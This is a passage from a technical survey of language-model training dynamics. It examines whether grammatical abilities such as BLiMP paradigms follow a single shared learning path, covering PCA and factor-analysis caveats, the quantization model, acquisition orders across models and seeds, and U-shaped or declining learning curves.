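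Their components also show where to look for differences between models. The first closely followed the loss, so it mostly measured how far training had gone. The second distinguished networks that had memorised their training tasks from networks using a method that also worked on new tasks. Some networks moved towards the general method before turning to memorisation, and someone who kept only the first component would have missed this change.

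Training creates a large first component because most accuracies rise. Any two quantities that increase over time will correlate, as children's height and vocabulary do. If accuracy on one phenomenon rises through 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and accuracy on another through 50, 70, 75, 80 and 82%, their correlation is 0.91, even if the model learns the two in entirely separate ways. Researchers can control for this shared rise by comparing different models at the same overall score and checking whether their remaining differences follow a pattern.

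A large first component can appear even without any upward trend. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes each step in a random direction, unrelated to the steps before. They proved that if the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the share of variance explained by component k is

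share of component k = 6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so two components account for roughly three quarters of the variation in a process with no structure. This happens because successive positions are close together. The biggest differences are between early and late positions, and the first component is the direction that separates them.

Even a random walk produces a smooth arch when its second component is plotted against its first, and a researcher could mistake that arch for a meaningful bend in learning. Carroll and colleagues warn about such arches. They trusted the turn in their own plots only because a separate measure, the networks' loss on new tasks, turned at the same time.

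If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component of a long walk is the direction of the drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the parameters of ResNet-50, a large image network, behaved much like a random walk with strong drift. BLiMP studies analyse accuracies instead, and 67 accuracies are too few for the exact percentages to apply. Researchers can get a suitable comparison by simulating random walks with as many paradigms and checkpoints as their data. Pooling several runs also helps, because unrelated walks move in different directions, but it does not remove a drift that all runs share.

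### Counting factors

Factor analysis takes in the same kind of table but treats each score as a mixture of shared and unshared parts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores, f is a list of abilities in place of the single-factor equation's g, L holds their weights, and e holds the remainders. Principal component analysis has no place for e, so quirks of individual tests end up in the components. Factor analysis keeps them apart.

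This separation makes factor analysis a suitable test of the single-factor claim but not of the sufficiency claim. If each model had its own unrelated strengths and weaknesses of about 8 points on every paradigm, factor analysis would assign them all to e and could still yield a single factor.

The number of factors is a separate problem, for which researchers often use parallel analysis:

1. Rescale every column of the table to a variance of 1, so that 67 paradigms have a total variance of 67.
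2. Calculate the eigenvalue of each component, which is the amount of this total that it accounts for.
3. Do the same for many tables of random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns.
4. Keep each leading factor whose eigenvalue exceeds what the random tables produce, usually their 95th percentile.

An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which is too generous for small samples. In a table of nine models and six benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which is above 1 but below the 95th percentile for shuffled data, 1.92. With very large samples, parallel analysis can also suggest too many factors. *semanticfa* (2026) reports that it suggested ten factors for 874,434 responses to a personality questionnaire designed around five traits, possibly because even tiny factors exceed the random values when there are so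 many responses.

The percentage of variance explained by the first factor also doesn't determine how many factors to keep. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, but parallel analysis still keeps up to three factors. Different versions of parallel analysis can also give different numbers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one version kept two factors and another kept three on the same eight measures.

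Parallel analysis has two further problems with checkpoints. First, the rows of its random tables are unrelated, whereas consecutive checkpoints of a run are nearly identical, so even a set of random walks would seem to contain a strong factor. Second, a strong first factor makes a second hard to detect. If the eigenvalues sum to 67 and the first accounts for 80% of that, the other 66 share about 13, or 0.2 each. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 1 would be five times as large as the typical remaining component, but parallel analysis would reject it because the second eigenvalue of a random table of this size is well above 1.

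*GENSTRAT* (2026) uses a better comparison for the second factor. The study tested 12 language models on 50 games and compared the second factor in their scores with the second factor in simulated tables generated from exactly one factor. In 19% of the simulated tables, the second factor was at least as large as in the real scores, so there was no good evidence for a second dimension. With only 12 models, though, the test could have missed a modest one.

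Removing a known common influence from scores can reveal more factors. When Kearns removed the effect of model size from scores on 19 tasks, parallel analysis suggested six factors instead of five. The corresponding step for checkpoints would be to remove the effect of the overall score.

### Item response models with one ability

Item response models work with individual questions. Here the data would be a pass or fail for each of BLiMP's 67,000 sentence pairs at each checkpoint. The model gives every checkpoint a single ability, θ, and every pair its own curve:

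probability of a pass = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The constant c is the chance of passing by guessing, which is 0.5 for a minimal pair. The pair's difficulty, β, is the ability at which a checkpoint passes with probability 0.75, and α determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. Kearns adapted this curve to the average score on a whole task by assuming that all the task's questions are equally difficult.

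The result is a Guttman scale that allows exceptions. A checkpoint with more ability is more likely to pass each pair, but it can fail an easy pair and pass a hard one by chance. Because α varies between pairs, two curves can cross, so the phenomenon that is easier early in training may be harder later. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, all pairs have the same α and there is no guessing. The number of passes then contains all the information in the data about ability, which is close to the sufficiency claim about the overall score.

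The central assumption is that once θ is known, passing one pair gives no further information about passing another. Researchers can check this by looking for pairs that checkpoints tend to pass or fail together even after accounting for θ. If all the ellipsis pairs group this way, the checkpoints differ in something specific to ellipsis. If there are no such groups, and adding a second ability does not improve predictions for new data, one ability is enough.

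The standard curve needs changing for BLiMP. It can never go below its 50% guessing floor or fall as ability rises, but some of GPT2-tiny's accuracies did both. A one-ability model using this curve would fit such results badly even if every language model went through exactly the same sequence, so a bad fit would not refute the sufficiency claim.

### A protocol for the sufficiency claim

The most direct test is to predict accuracies that played no part in fitting. Counting factors is no substitute: Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that parallel analysis kept only one factor for a set of benchmarks although several factors predicted most of the scores better. For BLiMP, a suitable protocol would be:

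1. Collect checkpoints from many separately trained models that differ in design, size, training text and seed. Choose checkpoints that are spread evenly over the range of overall scores, so that long plateaus don't dominate the results.
2. Set aside some complete models for testing. Neighbouring checkpoints are so alike that using some for fitting and others for testing would make prediction look far too easy.
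3. For each paradigm, calculate every checkpoint's average over the other 66 paradigms. Leaving out the target ensures that its own accuracy does not help to predict it.
4. Using the fitting models, draw a smooth curve that gives accuracy on the target paradigm for each value of this average. The curve must be free to bend and to fall.
5. Use the curve to predict the target paradigm in the models set aside, and record the errors.
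6. Compare the errors with measurement noise, with a prediction that ignores the overall score, and with a two-dimensional fit.

For the comparison with noise, let a be an observed accuracy and â the predicted one, both as fractions. Then

R = Σ(a − â)² / Σ(â(1 − â)/1000)

where the sums run over all the paradigms and checkpoints in the test. If the sufficiency claim is true, R should be close to 1, or slightly above it because the curves and averages contain some error of their own. With accuracies around 80%, typical errors of 3 points would give an R of about 6, and errors of 5 points about 16. A large test will detect even small departures from 1, so researchers should also report the errors in percentage points. An error of 3 points refutes the strict claim but might be good enough for many purposes.

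The prediction that ignores the overall score is the paradigm's average accuracy across the models used for fitting. Some paradigms are always easy and others always hard, so this average may predict accuracy fairly well. Only the improvement over this average is evidence that the overall score is informative.

For the two-dimensional fit, the researcher calculates the first two principal components of the other 66 accuracies, using only the fitting models, and predicts the target from both. If this greatly reduces the errors in unseen models, those models differ along a second dimension that the overall score leaves out. If the second dimension does not help and the errors are well above noise, the models may differ in ways peculiar to individual paradigms, which a few extra summary numbers would not capture.

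A harder version of the test leaves out the target's entire phenomenon. Some BLiMP paradigms are closely related, so a model's accuracy on one kind of determiner-noun agreement will help to predict its accuracy on another. Someone predicting an ability that nobody has tested would have no results from related paradigms to use. It would also be useful to hold out every model of one design, or every model trained on one corpus, because successful prediction for new seeds of a familiar design is weak evidence that it will work for unfamiliar designs.

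The protocol can detect the difference between the two runs that learned in opposite orders. With only two phenomena, the average of the others is the accuracy on the other phenomenon. If we use the average outcome at each score in run 1 to predict run 2, the predictions for the middle checkpoint are wrong by 50 points on both phenomena. Over all nine checkpoints, the root-mean-square error is about 18 points, while measurement noise is at most 1.6 points.

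## How far different models share one order, and why

Of the three readings of the one-dimensional claim, the shared-order claim has the broadest evidence, most of it from Liu and colleagues. They studied four families of models, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Unlike BLiMP, their tasks give the model a few solved examples in the prompt and require it to produce the exact answer, such as "running" for "run".

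### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composites, which chain simple operations together. In one composite, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING" by forming the gerund and putting it in capitals. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion tokens of training. Copying came first in all the models, along with easy questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Switching between capital and small letters came next, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder reasoning and many composites came last or not at all.

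With 80% accuracy as the criterion for acquisition, the rank correlation between two models' orders of acquisition ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The paper's text mentions nine models, but its correlation table includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Excluding it reduces the number of pairs from 45 to 36 and raises the average only to 0.82.

With a correlation of 0.81, two models would still put about one pair of tasks in five in opposite orders, if the ranks behave like normally distributed scores. The study also has only about 20 checkpoints for 91 tasks, so many tasks must share a checkpoint. The checkpoints can separate early tasks from late ones, but often cannot rank tasks learned close together.

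The table of correlations has a pattern that the average hides. Models of similar size agree better than models of different sizes:

| Models compared | Pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both with about 7 billion parameters or more | 15 | 0.88 |
| Both with less than 1.5 billion | 3 | 0.88 |
| One from each group | 18 | 0.75 |

The order for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correlates at 0.92 with the order for a Pythia model of similar size, which another developer trained on different text, but at only 0.72 with the order for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Training text seems to matter less than size here. The orders for Amber and Crystal, which both have 7 billion parameters, correlate at 0.87, even though Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal's data leaned towards computer code.

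Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never acquires as tied for last. Two small models tend to fail on the same tasks, so these ties may explain some of the effect of size. Relative thresholds avoid most of the ties, and they lower the average correlation to about 0.5 and that of the least similar pair to 0.08. The figure of 0.81 therefore probably reflects in part which tasks a model can learn at all.

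The composites test the more specific idea that a model acquires the parts of a task before the whole. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three before both. If the composite and its two parts came in random order, each outcome would have a probability of one third, so 54 of 76 is well above chance.

The tendency for models to learn composite tasks after their parts is probably less impressive than it looks, though. Most composites that required spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training, so they could not have come before their parts and don't test the pattern. The three cases in which models learned the composite before both parts all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used a sentence, while the composites used single words, so the simple task may have been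 harder than the step the composite needed. Models can also solve some other composites without doing every step. For example, the first letter of a reversed word is the original word's last letter, which a model can find without reversing anything.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite's whole learning curve without using any of its test results. They represented each task by a vector, the average of the model's internal activity on prompts it answered correctly. They predicted the missing curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across nine models, the predicted and actual curves had an average squared correlation of 0.68 to 0.84, with average errors of 7 to 20 percentage points.

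The squared correlation is a lenient measure because it can be high even when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. When the researchers used only simple tasks to predict composites in the 13-billion-parameter model, the squared correlation rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 points to 24. The result also does not show that learning has one dimension. The method uses dozens of learning curves and a map of which tasks resemble each other, and the map would be unnecessary if one overall score determined every curve. Because the vectors come from correct answers, the method also cannot place a task that the model always fails.

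### Repeated runs of one model

Comparisons between model families mix up several causes, so a cleaner test is to train the same model many times and change only the random seed. *Language acquisition* did this with 48 copies of GPT-2 and found that the orders in which they learned the probes correlated at 0.743. A copy counted as having learned a probe once it reached 90% of its own final accuracy on that probe. The correlation covers only the 64 of 96 probes on which every copy ended above chance, so ties for last place cannot have raised it. The copies agreed better than Liu and colleagues' models did under relative thresholds like this one, presumably because copies with the same design and training text reach similar final accuracies. Still, a correlation of 0.743 means that two copies learn more than a fifth of the pairs of probes in opposite orders.

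*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It added nine runs at each size to the existing one, for a total of 50. The new seeds changed both the starting parameters and how the training program packed documents into batches. Most runs went through the same phases at the same time. The models learned little of use before about step 1,000. The linguistic information in their internal representations then grew quickly until about step 10,000, after which the representations changed more slowly.

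The researchers measured this information by training small classifiers, called probes, to identify features such as parts of speech and the grammatical links between words. The probes' scores correlated at 0.99 between model sizes. This figure pools seven tasks and all the checkpoints, which raises the correlation because scores rise everywhere and some tasks are always easier than others. It is better evidence for a common timetable than for a common path in the strict sense.

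Agreement on individual questions was much lower. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that runs with different seeds gave to multiple-choice questions, using a chance-corrected measure similar to Fleiss' kappa. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models may all have been giving the same wrong default answers, and then settled at about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular options, 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Choshen and colleagues found agreement of 0.83 on BLiMP's sentence pairs. The two figures come from different tests and slightly different formulas, but they suggest that runs can reach the same accuracy, and perhaps learn tasks in the same order, while getting different items right.

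Two of the 50 runs stopped following the learning pattern the others shared. Both had 410 million parameters, and in both the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy fell. Their parameter statistics, such as the spread of the weights, had begun to differ from those of the other runs well before accuracy fell. Kishino and colleagues excluded the same two runs from their study of Pythia's training. That is reasonable for a study of normal training, but it means some of the measured consistency describes only runs that went well.

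Kishino and colleagues, who found that Pythia models of all sizes overlap along the leading components of their trajectories and separate along lower ones, also measured how far apart the models end up. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models give the same probabilities to the same texts. For the final checkpoints, in bits per byte of text, it was typically:

- 0.12 between two seeds of the 410-million-parameter model
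- 0.15 between models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters
- 1.7 between models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters

For comparison, another 1,000 training steps late in a run changed a model by about 0.01. Models trained from different seeds therefore differ measurably, but models of different sizes differ much more. Some of the difference between sizes is just progress, since the largest model has the lowest loss and has gone further along any common path. The paths also separate in plots of two lower components, the eleventh and twelfth, which is better evidence that the paths themselves differ. They overlap in plots of the first two components, as we would expect if the leading components mostly track how far training has gone.

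### Children and GPT-2

The idea of a fixed order of acquisition came to this field from the study of children, who learn at different speeds but tend to acquire the structures of their language in a similar sequence. Choshen and colleagues patterned their own research on that work. This raises the question of whether language models and children learn structures in the same order.

*Language acquisition* compared GPT-2 with 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and 6 years old. Other researchers had recorded the children's speech at home and counted a structure as learned if it occurred in a child's sample. They arranged 11 structures in three stages. Only three structures, one from each stage, had a good counterpart among the tests for language models:

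| Stage | What the children produced | What the models had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Make the verb agree in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Questions with words like "what" | Make the verb agree in a question |
| 3 | Relative clauses ("the boy that I saw") | Make the verb agree across a relative clause |

Of the 48 copies of GPT-2, 46 acquired the three kinds of agreement in the same order as children. The paper gives each copy a one-in-six chance of matching that order by luck, so the probability of 46 matches is about 10⁻³⁶. This calculation treats the copies as independent evidence about children, but they share a design and a training text. If something in the text makes agreement easiest in simple sentences, nearly every copy will acquire it there first. The consistency shows that GPT-2 has a stable order for these three tests. Comparing that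 order with the children's is a single comparison of three items, which would match by luck one time in six.

The models also may not have learned the third structure. A model can often choose the right verb by copying the number of the nearest noun, as in "The cat of the lady is hungry", where both nouns are singular. This trick fails when the nouns differ in number, and on those sentences the 48 copies scored no better than chance at stage three. Their success on the stage as a whole therefore seems to come from the trick. GPT-2 large, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text instead of 181 megabytes, scored above 75% on the sentences where the trick fails.

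Outside these three structures, the models' order sometimes looks odd to a linguist. The probe for agreement in simple sentences was one of the last to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and a test of long-distance questions was among the first. The paper suggests that this may be because the threshold is relative to each probe's final accuracy, so probes with a low final accuracy reach it more easily.

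The models also began learning some things before they had mastered others. Accuracy was already rising within the first 300 steps on 95% of the probes, including those the models finished learning last. The order of acquisition in GPT-2 therefore mainly reflects how quickly the models learned each probe, although some of the early gains could come from shortcuts such as the nearest-noun trick.

### Word frequency first, then longer sequences

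If models share an order, even roughly, something they have in common must cause it. One candidate is the task of predicting the next word. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* examines this with 1,418 checkpoints of three kinds of network. Transformers, the usual design, look back at all earlier words directly, while Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text from one word to the next. If the order depended on how transformers handle context, the other two should behave differently.

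The researchers trained six copies of each design on the same text in the same sequence, and also included existing transformers with up to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability that each checkpoint assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. For comparison, they calculated the probabilities of the same words under n-gram models, ranging from unigram models, which use no preceding words, to 5-gram models, which use four.

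The predictions of all three designs first came to resemble unigram probabilities, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer n-grams. As the resemblance to longer n-grams grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the three newly trained designs correlated with each other at 0.93 or more. All three learned from the same corpus, with its sentences in the same order, which could explain some of the agreement. But the Pythia transformers learned from different text and went through the same phases.

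The timing of the phases varied between models. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models, the smaller one reached them first. The timing also followed the number of training steps more closely than the number of tokens. The shared-order claim allows for these differences.

To measure how much of the behaviour such simple statistics explain, the researchers predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance, but only briefly, early in training, when the models' predictions most closely resembled plain word frequency. The models were alike at that point because they had all learned little more than how often each word occurs. The share then fell, though after the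 first steps it stayed at 50% or more even in the largest models.

The behavior that n-grams don't explain matters most for grammar, because choosing the right verb in a sentence with a long relative clause often takes more than five words of context. The shared progression through n-grams explains why GPT2-tiny resembled a unigram model first, and probably why some BLiMP accuracies rise or fall together early in training. It does not show whether island effects come before binding in every model once n-grams no longer explain most of the models' behavior. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV is also limited to models with fewer than 170 million parameters, trained on about 2 billion tokens.

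*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* concludes that the prediction task itself may be the largest cause of the phases, and perhaps the decisive one. But the task alone does not impose an order, since a network could in principle learn rare 5-grams before common words. We also need to know why training favours some regularities over others.

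### Simplicity and prerequisites

Networks trained by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that reduce the loss, tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias. A linear network, like the ones that Hacohen and Weinshall used to explain the order in which networks learn images, shows how it can arise. In the simplest linear case, the error along each independent direction in the data shrinks at every step according to

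error after t steps = initial error × (1 − ηλ)^t

Here η is the size of the adjustments and λ measures how much the data vary along that direction. The error halves in about 7 steps if ηλ is 0.1, and in about 69 if it is 0.01. The random starting point affects the initial error but not the rate, so models trained from different seeds learn the directions in much the same order.

This example also shows that simplicity and frequency are hard to separate. Suppose a direction in the data records whether some feature is present, and the feature occurs in a small share p of the examples. The variance along that direction is p(1 − p), or nearly p, so a feature ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn, although it is no more complicated. N-grams raise the same problem. Bigrams are simpler than 5-grams, and each bigram is also at least as common as any 5-gram that contains it.

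For real language models, the idea of simplicity is less precise. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often don't define the term precisely and that measures of function complexity cannot rank tasks. A useful explanation would have to measure the simplicity of, for example, the 67 BLiMP paradigms before looking at any learning curves, because it is easy to say after the fact that whatever a model learned first must have been simple.

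Prerequisites give a more definite reason for a shared order. If one skill is needed for another, every network that learns the second will already have the first. For example, a network can compute x⁸ by squaring its input three times, and squaring is much easier to learn than computing the eighth power directly. In language, making a verb agree with a distant subject presumably requires identifying the subject. Liu and colleagues' composites fit this pattern more often than chance would predict, with the reservations already given.

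But a network may find a shortcut and learn a skill without what a linguist would consider its prerequisite. Prerequisites also order only some pairs of skills. If agreement and island effects each build on the ability to recognise nouns, a network must learn to recognise nouns first, but it could learn the other two in either order. To derive a single sequence, we also need a rule for which skill a network learns next when it is ready to learn several.

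### Learning skills in order of use

The quantization model supplies such a rule. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed it to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as developers use more parameters or data, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. It rests on three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it.
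2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. Well-trained networks learn the most useful first, so all of them follow the same sequence.
3. The frequencies with which text requires the quanta follow a power law. A few quanta are useful very often and a great many are useful very rarely.

The first two hypotheses are enough to produce a one-dimensional path. Suppose there are only four skills, and each prediction needs exactly one of them. In this invented example, 40% of predictions need skill W, 30% need X, 20% need Y and 10% need Z. The loss on a prediction is 0 if the network has the skill and 1 if it does not. A network that has learned only W has an average loss of 0.6, but so does a network that has learned only X and Z, which together also cover 40% of predictions, so the average loss alone does not determine which skills a network has.

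The second hypothesis rules out the network with X and Z, because networks must learn W first and then X. The only possible losses are now 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and each determines how many skills the network has, and therefore which ones.

The general version of this argument uses the power law. If α is a positive constant, the share of predictions that need the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1). Michaud and colleagues assume that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a wherever it is needed. A network with the first n quanta still has the higher loss on predictions that need any later one. Adding up those predictions gives, approximately,

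L(n) = a + C × n^−α

where C is a constant that depends on a, b and α. The loss falls whenever n rises, so we can turn the formula round:

n = (C / (L − a))^(1/α)

The loss L determines n, and because networks learn skills in a common sequence, n determines which skills a network has. If accuracy on each BLiMP paradigm depends only on those skills, the loss determines the whole performance vector. Using the overall BLiMP score instead of the loss also requires assuming that no new skill lowers that score. GPT2-tiny's falling accuracies make this assumption uncertain, and if it is false, only the loss identifies a point on the path.

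In its simplest version, the model also predicts that a small network after long training and a large one after short training should know the same things if they have the same loss. This version assumes that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with twice as many parameters has room for twice as many quanta. It also assumes that rarer quanta need proportionally more training steps. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes about 25 times as many steps. Adding parameters or steps therefore only moves the network further along the same sequence. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on this idea for models that must reuse a limited corpus. In its formula, model size and unique data together determine one hidden quantity, the number of skills learned, which governs the loss.

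Michaud and colleagues first checked the model on an artificial problem made of 500 puzzles with power-law frequencies. In each puzzle, the network had to work out whether three particular bits among 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average over all puzzles declined smoothly. Networks solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, but the results for networks of different sizes were noisier than those for different amounts of data. The researchers thought the random starting parameters might influence which puzzles a network learned. That would be an exception to the second hypothesis even in a problem designed to satisfy it.

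The evidence from language is much weaker. In six Pythia models, loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. Given that exponent, the theory predicts that the sizes of the quanta fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, which the researchers considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. This agrees with the theory, but so would a wide range of other values.

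The small exponent makes it hard to infer a model's skills from its loss. With α = 0.083, the number of quanta varies as the reducible loss (L − a) to the power −12. A 1% error in the reducible loss therefore produces an error of about 13% in the number of quanta, and halving the reducible loss requires about 4,000 times as many quanta. Even if the theory were exactly right, two networks with nearly equal losses could differ by many rare skills. They would still share the common skills, which every network in the comparison would have learned long before.

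Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They can explain this if most tokens need several quanta, but they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes discrete skills, notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Even if skills are not discrete, a network that learned them all gradually, but always at the same relative speeds, would still follow a one-dimensional path.

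### When frequency changes the order

If frequency determines the order, a corpus with different frequencies should produce a different order. Take the four skills again and suppose that a second corpus needs Y for 40% of predictions and W for only 20%, with X and Z unchanged. A network that trains on it learns Y first, then X, then W:

| Number of skills | Trained on corpus 1 | Trained on corpus 2 | Loss of each on its own corpus | Loss of the second network on corpus 1 |
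|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | Y | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | W, X | Y, X | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | W, X, Y | Y, X, W | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | W, X, Y, Z | Y, X, W, Z | 0 | 0 |

Each network has the same loss on its own corpus after the same number of skills, but until the third skill they have learned different skills. Testing both on corpus 1 shows the difference, because the second network's loss there takes the values 0.8 and 0.5, which the first network's never does. The difference disappears once both have learned the skills whose order differs. Choshen and colleagues similarly found that the effect of changing GPT2-tiny's corpus shrank with training, although other explanations would fit that too. The high correlation between Amber and Crystal does not refute the prediction, because translation may still be rarer than copying in a corpus with more code, and then the model predicts no change in the order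 in which the two are learned.

The original quantization model treats the quanta as independent and ranks them by frequency alone. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency with prerequisites. They start from the fact that each training step averages the adjustments that many examples call for. A skill that more examples need gets a stronger push, but a skill that is further from what the network can already do needs more pushing. This gives an approximate learning time of

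time to learn a skill ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is its conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given the skills that the network already has. Learning a prerequisite lowers κ for the skills that build on it. If κ is the same for every skill, the formula reduces to the original rule that frequent skills come first.

Minniti and colleagues tested both parts of the formula on artificial puzzles. Among 64 equally complex puzzles, the networks learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In a second experiment, the answers to some puzzles (the parents) could serve as an intermediate step in solving others (the children). When the children appeared in training only 1.1 times as often as the parents, the networks learned the parents first. When the same children appeared five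 times as often, the networks learned most of them before the parents and seemed to solve them directly instead of building on the parents. A network can therefore skip a prerequisite if the later skill is frequent enough in the corpus to be learned directly.

These experiments used small artificial problems, and Minniti and colleagues say they have not yet tested the framework on natural language. They also trained a small transformer to write numbers out in words, and it tended to learn a component later when fewer examples needed it. That task has a compact set of rules, unlike most of language.

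If the formula does carry over to language models, models of different designs may learn skills in different orders, because a skill's complexity, κ, can vary with the design. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of examples need skill G and 4% need skill H. In one network G has a complexity of 5 and H a complexity of 1, so their learning times are in the ratio 50 to 25 and the network learns H first, even though H is rarer. In a network whose design reduces the complexity of G to 2, the ratio is 20 to 25 and G comes first. This could happen even if both networks trained on the same text. Loss would then identify a network's skills only within a group of models for which the same skills are complex.

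## Grammatical phenomena that stall or get worse during training

Choshen and colleagues found clusters of BLiMP paradigms on which GPT2-tiny got worse during training. Such declines would not occur if BLiMP accuracy followed the quantization model, in which a network accumulates skills and never loses one. To see how common they are, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) later examined every paradigm's learning curve separately in ten models in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*.

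### Nine shapes of curve

Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained four of the models themselves, using Meta's Llama transformer design. Two had about 3 million parameters and two had about 11 million. At each size, one model trained on 10 million tokens and the other on 100 million, from a mixture that included speech to children, film dialogue and Wikipedia. These four finished with overall scores between 64% and 71%. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest Pythia model finished at 65% and the three largest at 82%.

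The researchers tested 19 checkpoints of each model, ten from the first tenth of training and nine from the rest. They sorted the 670 curves into nine shapes by judgement, with the help of fitted polynomials, so the share of curves in each shape is approximate. They called four shapes well-behaved and five ill-behaved. The ill-behaved curves either decline without recovering or never settle.

| Type of curve | Llama models | Pythia models |
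|---|---|---|
| Quick early rise, then a plateau | 33% | 46% |
| Slow start, rapid rise, then a plateau (S-shaped) | 12% | 13% |
| Dip, then recovery (U-shaped) | 12% | 4% |
| No change | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting decline or oscillation (ill-behaved) | 27% | 22% |

The last row understates how often accuracy falls, because a U-shaped curve counts as well-behaved. Including U-shaped curves, accuracy falls at some stage in about 40% of the Llama curves and 26% of the Pythia curves. A flat curve can also have low accuracy, since a paradigm that stays at 30% throughout training counts as stable.

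Larger models had fewer ill-behaved curves. The share was 25 to 40% in the Llama models and the two smallest Pythias, and 15 to 20% in the larger Pythias, still 10 to 13 of the 67 paradigms. Phenomena with erratic curves in small models often had them in large models too. When Bunzeck and Zarrieß plotted all the curves by similarity, curves for the same phenomenon tended to group together more than curves for the same model. This gives some support to the idea that models share a learning path, including its erratic parts.

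The two families are hard to compare because their checkpoints cover different amounts of text. One Pythia training step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so five steps use as much text as a Llama model that trains on 10 million tokens. If the ten early checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first Pythia checkpoint comes after about 1,400 steps. The checkpoints would miss any dip before then, which could explain why so few Pythia curves are U-shaped.

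In tests of 705 checkpoints on Chinese minimal pairs, accuracy on many phenomena also followed a U-shaped curve, dipping and then recovering. Children are said to do something similar with the English past tense. They first say "went", then "goed", an error that shows they have learned the regular rule, and later "went" again. Some scholars think this effect is weaker than textbooks suggest.

### How an average can hide a swap

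Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, show how accuracy can fall while a model is learning. They tested subject-verb agreement in the PolyPythias runs, including sentences where another noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the athlete near the bikes is". They looked at each combination of singular and plural separately.

The models went through three phases. At first they nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", because "is" is more common in the training text. They then began to make the verb agree with the noun next to it, whether or not that noun was the subject. Finally, they improved on all combinations. The table below simplifies these phases to accuracies of 0% and 100%.

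| Sentence | Always "is" | Follow the nearest noun | Follow the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike is | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The athlete near the bikes is | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The athletes near the bike are | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The athletes near the bikes are | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Between the first phase and the second, accuracy on the second sentence falls by 100 points and accuracy on the fourth rises by 100. The average stays at 50, so someone who saw only the average would think the model had learned nothing. In the real models, the swap happened between about steps 128 and 512, and the average improved little until steps 256 to 512.

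The nearest-noun shortcut fails on the second sentence, but it lowers the loss because the noun nearest to the verb in ordinary text is often its subject. Training can therefore lead a model to use the shortcut before it can identify subjects reliably. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) followed a million individual tokens through five training runs. It describes a similar shift from short word sequences to longer context, and warns that aggregate curves often miss fluctuations in individual examples.

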